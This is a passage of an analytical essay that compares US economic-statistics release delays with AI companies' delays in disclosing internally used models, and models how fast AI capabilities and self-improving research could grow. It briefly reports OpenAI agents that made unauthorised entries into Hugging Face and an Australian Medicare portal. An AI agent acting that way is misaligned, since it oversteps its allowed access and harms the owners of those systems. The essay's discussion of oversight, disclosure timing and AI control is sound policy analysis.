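| Firms' use of AI | Two weeks | Every two weeks | Roughly 20–30 | New question wording in late 2025 |

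The jobs report combines a survey of employers, which gives the number of jobs on payrolls, with a survey of households, which gives the unemployment rate. Both normally cover the part of the month that includes the 12th, so the table counts from 12 September. According to BLS's *CES News Release Dates* (2026), the report typically comes out on the third Friday after the week containing the 12th. For February to November 2026, the delay was 20 to 26 days from the 12th.

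BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP, about a month apart, as more data come in. BEA's *Release Schedule* gives 23 December as the date of the third estimate for July to September 2026.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) explains that the output figures come from GDP data and most of the hours from the employer survey. BLS therefore can't calculate productivity until GDP data are available, and a revision to either source can change the result.

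Total factor productivity is output divided by labour and capital combined. It comes closer than the other series to measuring improvements in technology, though it also reflects economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) put growth in 2025 at 0.8% for private businesses outside farming. That figure is preliminary because BLS had data on only six broad types of capital for 2025, versus 90 for earlier years.

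The Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. It divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and every two weeks asks the firms in one group whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The answers don't show how much a firm uses AI or how capable the AI is. An AI company whose staff switch to a far stronger internal model counts as one user both before and after the switch. The results also depend on the question's wording. The reported share of users jumped in late 2025 when the bureau, which had originally asked about AI used in producing goods or services, widened the question to any business function.

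### How far a first figure can move

BLS first estimated that employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026, then raised the figure to 60,000 on 6 November (AskTraders, *US Jobs Report Preview*, 2026). On 4 December it cut September's figure to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000*, 2026), so anyone who took the November revision as a sign of strength was misled. But the survey's margin of error for one month's change is more than 100,000 jobs either way, so none of the three September figures was clearly different from zero.

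The largest corrections come once a year, when BLS replaces its survey-based count for March with a nearly complete count from state unemployment insurance records. It then adjusts the preceding months to match. In September 2025, BLS estimated that this benchmark would lower the count for March 2025 by 911,000 jobs, or about 76,000 for each month since the previous benchmark. BLS published the final revision, which was only slightly smaller, on 11 February 2026, when the March count was 336 days old.

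In January 2026, official figures showed that US employers had added 584,000 jobs during 2025. The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026) puts the revised gain at 9,700 a month, or about 116,000 for the year. The benchmark revision and later monthly revisions together removed four fifths of the reported growth.

A benchmark can also introduce errors. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* points out that many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give BLS but not in insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. Benchmarking the headcounts to those records would then remove jobs that exist.

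Growth figures can also be revised down and then back up. BEA's three estimates of GDP growth for January to March 2026 were 2.0%, 1.6% and 2.1% at an annual rate, according to its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*. On 30 September BEA raised the figure again, to 2.5%. BLS first put productivity growth for the same quarter at 0.8%, as investingLive (2026) reported in May. It lowered that estimate in June because of the weaker GDP estimate, according to Quartz (2026), but by September the figure was back at 0.8%.

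A figure left unchanged in one revision can still change in the next. BLS put productivity growth for April to June at 1.4% on 6 August and left it there on 3 September. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that BLS raised the figure to 2.1% in November because output had grown faster than it first estimated. Total factor productivity figures can keep changing for longer. In December 2025, BLS's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised its estimate of 2024 growth for private business by 0.2 percentage points to 1.5%, and three months later BLS put it at 1.6%.

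### A change that begins on 1 January

Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a new technology began to raise annual growth in output per hour across the economy from 2% to 4%, and employers began hiring less. The table shows when each series would first include these changes, with 1 January as day 0. The 2027 dates for total factor productivity assume BLS keeps to its recent calendar.

| Series | First period affected | First published | Later revisions |
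|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Pay period including 12 January | 11 February 2026 (day 41) | 3 April 2026 (day 92), then the benchmark on 5 February 2027 (day 400) |
| GDP | January–March | End of April 2026 (about day 119) | 25 June (day 175), then 30 September (day 272) |
| Labour productivity | January–March | 7 May 2026 (day 126) | November 2026 (about day 308) |
| Total factor productivity | All of 2026 | March 2027 (about day 440) | December 2027 (about day 720) |

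The first published figures would show only part of the change. BLS compares each quarter's average productivity with the previous quarter's. Two extra points of growth a year would raise the level by 0.5% by the end of March, but by only 0.25% on average over the quarter. At an annual rate, that is one extra point of growth, half the true increase. The April–June figure, published on 6 August, would be the first to show the full increase. Total factor productivity figures compare annual averages, so the first to show the full change would be the figure for 2027, published around March 2028.

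Random variation causes a much longer delay. In BLS's data for the ten quarters from January 2024 to June 2026, productivity growth in the business sector ranged from −1.0% to 5.2%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Suppose that quarters vary independently with that standard deviation and that everyone knows the old pace exactly. After *n* quarters of the faster pace, the average increase is 2 − 1/*n* points, with a standard error of 2/√*n*. The increase takes ten quarters to reach three standard errors.

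BLS would publish its first figure for the tenth quarter in August 2028, 31 months after the change began. Publication takes up little more than one of those months, so publishing a few weeks earlier would hardly shorten the wait. The wait would be shorter if weak quarters tended to follow strong ones, because their errors would partly cancel out.

### What the 2025 shutdown did to the calendar

The agencies can keep to their calendars only while the government is open, and a shutdown closed much of it for 43 days from 1 October 2025. In the last column, time again runs from the middle of the reference period.

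| Figure | Planned | Published | Days late | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, July–September 2025, first figure | 30 October | 23 December | 54 | 130 |
| Productivity, July–September 2025, first figure | 6 November | 8 January | 63 | 146 |
| GDP, October–December 2025, first figure | 29 January | 20 February | 22 | 97 |
| GDP, October–December 2025, second figure | 26 February | 13 March | 15 | 118 |
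| GDP, October–December 2025, third figure | 27 March | 9 April | 13 | 145 |

In November 2025, BEA cancelled its first estimate of GDP for the July–September quarter and planned two estimates instead of three, the second on 22 January (*Economic Release Schedule Updates*, BEA 2025). There was no official GDP figure for any period after June until 23 December. The Productivity Institute notes that the productivity report was two months late, a longer delay than the shutdown.

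The agencies caught up gradually. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) came out 22 days late. BEA's *Economic Release Schedule Update* postponed the second estimate by 15 days, and the third was 13 days late. Between the first and third estimates, estimated growth for the quarter fell from 1.4% to 0.5%. By May 2026, the first productivity figure again took its usual 82 days.

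BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) has no household data for October 2025 because BLS did not collect them during the government shutdown, so that month will never have an official unemployment rate.

### Two ways to call a recession

Anyone who has to act on figures like these needs a rule for deciding when they show a real downturn. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit, sets the accepted dates of recessions. The committee looks for a significant fall in activity across the economy that lasts more than a few months, and it has no deadline for announcing a recession.

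| Recession began | NBER announced the start | Recession ended | NBER announced the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 |

The committee announced the start of each recession between four months and a year after it began. Two of the recessions were already over by the time of the announcement, and the 2001 recession ended in the same month as its announcement. Only the 2008 announcement came early enough for someone who waited for it to act well before the recession ended.

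The committee waits so that it won't have to change its dates when the agencies revise their figures. That suits historians, but an emergency programme that waited for the announcement would usually start too late. The committee was fastest in 2020, when the economy shrank so sharply that no plausible revision could have changed its conclusion.

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, proposed a faster rule in 2019. She wanted it to trigger automatic payments to households in a recession, without waiting for Congress to agree that one had begun. The trigger is met when

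latest three-month average of the unemployment rate − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

Anyone can calculate this within minutes of a jobs report. The threshold was reached in spring 2008, more than half a year before the NBER's announcement, and again on 8 May 2020, a month before that year's announcement.

The Sahm rule gave a false alarm in 2024, when no recession followed. Unemployment was 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, a three-month average of 4.13%. That was 0.53 points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.6%, according to the July report, published on 2 August. Business output grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in that quarter. Sahm herself had doubted that a recession was under way. Unemployment had risen partly because more people, including recent immigrants, were looking for work, while layoffs stayed low.

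A shrinking supply of workers could cause the opposite mistake. In November 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and it averaged 4.1% from September to November. The Straits Times reports that fewer people are competing for work because of tighter immigration policy and retirements, and that some economists think the country may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Hiring could then weaken considerably before the Sahm rule gave a signal.

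The missing October figure also means that the rule's averages ending in October, November and December 2025 cannot be calculated as Sahm defined them. This did no harm because unemployment fell afterwards, but a recession that began that autumn would have been harder to recognise.

### Before there is anything to measure

A new technology can take much longer to have a measurable economic effect than statisticians take to publish the figures. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, after firms had redesigned their plants around motors on individual machines. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. Faster surveys would not have found the gains from electricity in 1890, because most of those gains did not yet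 exist.

Before an AI model first used inside its developer can affect national productivity, the company has to release the model or use it to build something else. Customers then have to adopt the product, change how they work and produce more with the same effort. In its report on total factor productivity, BLS calls productivity a long-run measure because changes in production take time to implement.

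AI already shows up in economic statistics through construction. According to the Straits Times, spending on data centres reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Builders added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of the year and factories added 101,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Economists attribute part of this hiring to building data centres and their power supply. Companies are spending in the hope of future demand, so these figures don't measure what the newest models can do and would be the same if the models turned out to be disappointing.

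The cause of a change in employment is also hard to identify. A weak jobs report can reflect interest rates, trade policy, immigration or automation, and BLS does not report how much each contributed. If AI had removed 50,000 jobs in November 2026 while data centre construction added 50,000, the national total would be the same as if neither had happened.

### Why a better internal model may not raise GDP

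National accountants usually measure output by what buyers pay. Software that a firm writes for its own use has no buyer, and neither does most of the research it does for itself. BEA therefore values both at their production cost, mainly staff pay, purchased goods and services, and wear on equipment, and counts them as investment, which is part of GDP. BLS estimates the country's stock of research by adding up each year's research spending, adjusted for price changes and depreciation.

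A hypothetical AI company spends $10 billion on research in both 2026 and 2027. At the start of 2027, its staff get a new internal model and make twice as much progress per dollar. Valued at cost, its research is worth $10 billion in both years. If the company instead used the model to match its 2026 progress for $5 billion, its measured investment would fall by half, even though it had become better at research.

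Adjusting research spending for prices would do little to reveal a sudden productivity gain at one AI company. To measure real growth, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis divides spending by a price index. For research, that index is based largely on the cost of inputs, with an adjustment for productivity in the wider economy, which one company's gain would barely change.

A better internal model can still raise measured output in other ways. The company may spend more on research because each dollar achieves more, or it may use the model to improve a product and sell more of it. Revenue from selling access to the model itself also counts, at market prices, but it appears in the statistics only after the model is released.

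Valuing research at cost is reasonable because the alternatives are worse for most purposes. An unreleased model has no known market price, and the company's own estimate could be far too high. Two statisticians working from the same payroll and computing bills should arrive at about the same cost. Valuing at cost is a sound way to record how much a country invests, but it does not measure how productive that investment has become.

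### Dates fixed before anyone knows the figures

BLS has already set the dates of its jobs reports for 2027, and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists them through the November report on 3 December. BLS also announced that it would release the 2026 preliminary benchmark at 10 a.m. on 28 August, as Newsquawk reported. The dates are set before anyone knows whether the news will be good or bad, so an agency cannot quietly postpone bad news.

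BLS published its jobs report on schedule on 4 December 2026, in time for the Federal Reserve's meeting of 8–9 December, even though the news was bad. Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs in November, but BLS reported a loss of 6,000 and lowered its figures for the two previous months by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

The agencies also make their mistakes easy to find. BLS's productivity reports show previous and revised figures side by side and explain which source data changed. Its technical notes describe where the hours and output data come from and what the figures leave out. Outsiders can therefore work out how much first figures usually change and allow for it, which they can't do when a publisher corrects its figures silently or not at all.

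Independence matters as much as openness. The firms and politicians the figures might embarrass do not produce them. But this protection has limits. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of BLS hours after a weak jobs report with large downward revisions, and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged. Her staff kept publishing on the same schedule, and the later benchmark revision showed that the jobs figures had been too high, not too low.

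## How the delays compare, and how much AI progress fits into them

US labour productivity figures first appear 82 days after the middle of the quarter they describe. OpenAI took 83 days to tell an Australian agency that an AI agent had got into a government portal. National productivity hardly changes in that time, but AI models may improve by more than half on one common measure.

### The delays side by side

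Delays in the table run from first internal use unless the last column gives another starting point. The "invented case" is the company whose engineers get a new model on 11 January 2027.

| Case or rule | What starts the clock | Who decides when it starts | Who is told | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The decision to announce | Anthropic | The public | 42 |
| Anthropic's 30-day clause | A determination that an internal model is in scope | Anthropic | The public | 30 from the determination, otherwise no limit |
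| GPT-6 Astra | Test results | OpenAI | The public | 1 from OpenAI's conclusion, otherwise unknown |
| Hugging Face breach | An investigation of another alarm | OpenAI | The public | 56 from the agents' first unauthorised internet access |
| Medicare portal | A search of old records | OpenAI | An Australian agency | 83 from the intrusion |
| California's summaries | A reporting date | The company | A state agency | 14–104 with quarterly reports and a two-week assessment, no limit without an assessment |
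| New York's summaries | A reporting date | The company, if the state office agrees | A state office | As in California |
| EU compute notice | Training compute, or plans that make it certain | The company, through its plans | European Commission | 105 before first internal use (invented case) |
| EU Model Report | Market entry | The company, within the courts' reading of the law | EU AI Office | 119, or 0 if internal use counts (invented case) |
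| METR's review of four companies | An agreed four-week window | METR and the companies | The public | 64–92 for a model first used during the window |
| Proposal by Delaney and colleagues | First internal use of a riskier model | The company, within a set definition | A regulator | 14 |
| US jobs report | A published calendar | BLS | Everyone | 20 from mid-period |
| US labour productivity | A published calendar | BLS | Everyone | 82 from mid-period |
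| US total factor productivity | A published calendar | BLS | Everyone | 260 from mid-period |

In days alone, AI companies' delays compare well with those of statistical agencies. Mythos Preview became public in about half the time it takes to publish a productivity figure, and OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra within a day. But OpenAI also chose when to test Astra, and in nearly every AI row of the table, the company has some say over the date from which the delay is counted.

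The observed AI delays are also likely shorter than typical delays, because the table includes only models that outsiders have heard of. If a company has used a model for a year without mentioning it, that delay is still growing and is missing from the table.

### Are internal periods getting shorter?

The public record is too thin to confirm the impression of Delaney and colleagues that internal periods have become shorter since GPT-4.

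| Model | Known period | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released 2023) | About six months | Safety research, risk assessment and further development before release |
| GPT-5 (2025) | At least three weeks | METR's access for testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 (2026) | Unknown | Pistillo reports apparent internal use before release, without dates |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 42 days | First internal use to announcement |
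| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | At least 46 days, if the tests in July involved Astra itself | A test of a model from the same family to the start of release |
| An Anthropic model that finished training in July 2026 | At least 97 days, if staff used it at once | End of training to METR's report, which listed it as unreleased |

Each row measures something different. During GPT-4's six months, OpenAI was still testing and changing the model, so ordinary staff may have had it for less time. All the figures except those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from 2026, so they can't establish a trend on their own. GPT-4's long delay may also have been unusual for its time.

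Figures for how long outside testers had access are easier to find than dates of internal use, but they are also incomplete. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked, includes only models with a published duration. It warns that many developers never gave one and that the list may not represent the industry. Companies have less reason to publish a testing period of four days than one of four weeks.

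A release may not end the period of internal-only use either. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep their largest models and sell smaller ones trained to imitate them. Outsiders could not then tell from the smaller model's release date how long staff had been using the larger one. If companies start to hold back models that speed up AI research, any shortening of the delay before release since GPT-4 could reverse.

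### From days to doublings

A delay matters more when models improve faster. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, it grows during a delay by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time).

The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or about 122 days.

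| Delay | Days | Growth if horizons double in 89 days | Growth if they double in 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first internal use to announcement | 42 | 1.39 times | 1.27 times |
| Labour productivity, first figure | 82 | 1.89 times | 1.59 times |
| A 90-day reporting cycle | 90 | 2.02 times | 1.67 times |
| Longest wait for a quarterly summary after a two-week assessment | 104 | 2.25 times | 1.81 times |
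| Total factor productivity, first figure | 260 | 7.6 times | 4.4 times |

At the faster pace, a ten-hour horizon would grow to almost 14 hours in the six weeks before the Mythos Preview announcement, and to about 20 hours in 90 days.

The conversion also shows why a shorter internal period does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between insiders and the public. METR's January data gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. At that pace, GPT-4's six months correspond to growth by a factor of 1.9. With an 89-day doubling time, the same growth takes only 83 days, so an internal period could have halved since GPT-4 and still leave outsiders just as far behind.

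METR attaches limits to these figures. In March 2026 it corrected its modelling, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A cut of that size at the end of a two-year trend would lengthen the doubling time by only a few days. More seriously, METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that an early version of Mythos Preview, the model whose 42 days the table converts, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A long horizon also doesn't make a model dependable, because the model still fails half the tasks of that length. And the time horizon does not measure skill at cyberattacks or biology, so a factor of 1.39 can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold in either field.

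#### A jump does not follow the curve

The formula describes smooth growth, but a company gains new abilities one model at a time. In a simple example, a company starts using a new model internally every 178 days and announces each one 42 days later. At the faster pace, 178 days is two doublings, so each model has four times the horizon of the last. For those 42 days, staff work with a model that has four times the horizon of any the public knows about, and for the other 136 days there is no gap. The factor of 1.39 is the geometric average over the whole cycle (2 doublings × 42/178 = 0.47 doublings). It fairly summarizes how far behind outsiders are over the years, but it greatly understates the gap during the 42 days when a warning would matter.

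Individual models also depart from the trend. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its earlier releases, with gains above the previous trend. A regulator extrapolating from earlier models would have expected a weaker model. A single ability can change even more abruptly than an overall score. If an attack takes ten steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack in 11% of attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 95% raises the overall rate to 60%.

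### If AI research feeds on itself

So far the doubling time has been a constant. The strongest argument that a few weeks matter is that the doubling time may shrink, because better models can do more of the research that produces better models.

Economists often model research as a process in which more researchers find more improvements, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In most industries, the difficulty rises fast enough that steady progress takes ever more researchers. AI research could differ once AI can do it, because a more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could outweigh the rising difficulty and speed up progress considerably.

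*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, works through the mathematics. In the standard model, A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, and it grows at a rate of

k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

The constant k sets the starting pace. λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The model assumes that AI can do research as well as people and that computing power stays fixed. If λ is greater than β, then r is above 1 and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

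The next table shows the speeds this implies if efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. The values of r are illustrations, not estimates.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 275 days | 389 | 551 | 779 | 1,102 |
| 1 | 230 days | 230 | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| 1.5 | 195 days | 138 | 97 | 69 | 49 |

With r at 1.5, a 42-day delay covers about 20% of the first doubling and most of the fifth doubling, which begins 16 months after the start. By then, a quarterly report that was adequate at the beginning would arrive almost two doublings late. With r at 0.5, the same report becomes more useful every year because progress slows.

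The outcome therefore depends on r, which nobody has measured well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of research returns, with a ratio of λ to β of about 1. If AI labour were the only input to research, r would then equal 1, and progress would neither speed up nor slow down. A modest error in the estimate could mean that progress does one or the other.

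#### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the equation, an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it, but in practice a company has to train a model, test it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this delay the generation time. Progress can accelerate a great deal while the generation time stays fixed, but it can't approach the vertical line on a graph that some mathematical models predict unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero.

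Generation time is also a practical way to judge a reporting delay. A report that arrives on day 42 describes the newest model or the one just before it if a generation takes 90 days, but a model three generations old if a generation takes 14 days. The three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's autumn review may not have been successive generations, because a company can train several models of different sizes at once. Even so, a three-month outside review can easily begin with one model and come out when staff are using two newer ones.

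The essay gives several reasons to worry about such a speed-up. Each release would be a larger jump, so society would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful models. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a wider lead in ability. Safety research and public debate might not speed up as much as the models do. The essay's list of possible responses includes limits on how much a model's abilities may increase in a month, and compulsory pauses at certain levels. Quarterly reports would be too infrequent to enforce a monthly limit.

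### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They measure ability with the index from Epoch AI that Anthropic also adapted. The condition is

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the ratio of the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1. The 6.5 measures how much the index rises with efficiency, which is about 4.5 points per doubling. For the middle term, one more point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5), or the gains fade from one round to the next.

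The paper estimates the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give 4% per point.

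Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and small changes in the inputs can reverse the result:

- **When the gain arrived.** If almost all of the fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the recent return is 15% a point, right at the threshold. The authors themselves think that the return has been rising.
- **How fast algorithms improve.** They use an estimate of threefold a year, but also list a newer one of tenfold. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of the gain.
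- **How fast research effort grows.** OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms improve, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher.

On this evidence, a self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun by September 2026, but the margin is too small to rely on for long.

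Short delays could still do harm even if a finding of this kind were correct, because companies are adding researchers and chips, which can speed up progress without making it self-sustaining. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, 42 days contain as much progress as 84 days did before. In an August 2025 forecasting exercise that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. At triple the earlier pace, 42 days would contain as much progress as 126 days did before.

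#### Spurts and narrow gains

The acceleration might also be brief or lopsided. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process whose total cost is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can reduce. If both parts cost the same at first, making one free doubles overall efficiency, and then the gains stop. They call this a growth spurt. It could end before a statistical agency, or even a company using its own index of progress, had enough data to recognise it.

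They also think that rapid gains in narrow abilities are more likely in the near term than rapid, broad gains. Progress would be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in software and mathematics, and slower in work that depends on judgment or messy information. That would soften the effect on the economy. But a computer can also easily check whether a cyberattack has worked, so the response window for hacking could shrink with little visible effect on most of the economy.

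### Effects that wait for adoption

Another reason to care less about delays of weeks applies however fast research moves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a more capable model affects society only through a long chain of causes. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so governments can worry less about how fast developers improve it.

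Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* divide the chain into four stages. The first is a new method, such as language models, and the second is a product, such as a code editor built on one. In the third, early adopters use the product, as when individuals make simple apps with the editor. In the last, adaptation, people change how they make and use software to suit the technology. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are obvious. A smarter model does not remove such obstacles, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect self-improving AI to remove them.

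This argument is persuasive for jobs and productivity. If an effect takes ten years to spread, a 104-day delay uses up about 3% of the preparation time. The history of electric power in factories also supports the argument, as does the small effect of AI seen so far in productivity figures.

The argument is much weaker for harm that begins inside the developer. An AI company is the first to use its own model, and its engineers can start the same day, with no sales process or outside approval. Also, neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had chosen to use the OpenAI agents that got into their systems.

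Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep AI under control even if its goals are imperfect, and that doing so is not particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. They say a reader can reject this argument and still accept their view of the economy. The summer's incidents are evidence that control is harder than they claim. But if OpenAI is right that its ordinary customer safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, the company failed to use a control it already had. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than a failure of every known control would.

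Their principle that risk begins with deployment can even support an early trigger, since internal use is a form of deployment. They also want better measurement of current AI, and planned to turn their public ranking of AI agents into a system that warns when agents cross capability thresholds. Such a system could test an internal model only if the developer allowed it.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different assumptions. The models of self-reinforcing progress assume that AI can take over nearly all research work, and that neither limited computing power nor the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows progress. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues assumes that an 18-month average describes the present. The slow-adoption argument assumes that harm has to pass through products and customers. Someone could accept that AI will spread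 slowly through the economy and still want to hear about a new hacking ability within days.

### Late on schedule, or late without a limit

A delay matters more when the thing being measured changes quickly. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, it rises by less than 0.5% in the 82 days before the first productivity figure appears. AI time horizons grow by 59% to 89% over the same period. An 82-day-old productivity figure is therefore still nearly right, apart from revisions, but a description of a company's best model that is just as old may be badly wrong.

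The causes of the delays also differ. Statistical agencies need most of the time before publication to collect and combine data from a very large number of employers. An AI company already has its test results and records of who uses which model, and could send a short notice the same day. Most of the avoidable delay in the AI cases came from checking, deciding and choosing when to publish. Research automation is the exception, because nobody can measure a change in pace in a day.

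Economic statistics have two strengths that AI disclosures mostly lack. They cover the whole economy, so no firm can keep its activity out of the national total by staying silent, and readers know how late each figure will be. When an AI company publishes nothing for 90 days, outsiders can't tell whether it has no new model, has one it considers unremarkable, or has not yet decided.

A fixed calendar would not be enough for AI, however, because the same number of days contains more progress as the pace rises. To keep growth during the delay below a chosen factor g, the delay must be no longer than

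doubling time × log₂ g.

For a factor of 1.25, the limit is 39 days if horizons double every four months and 29 days if they double every 89 days. If the faster pace doubled, the limit would fall to 14 days. BLS can keep roughly the same timetable for decades, but a law that gives AI companies 90 days becomes more lenient every time AI progress speeds up.
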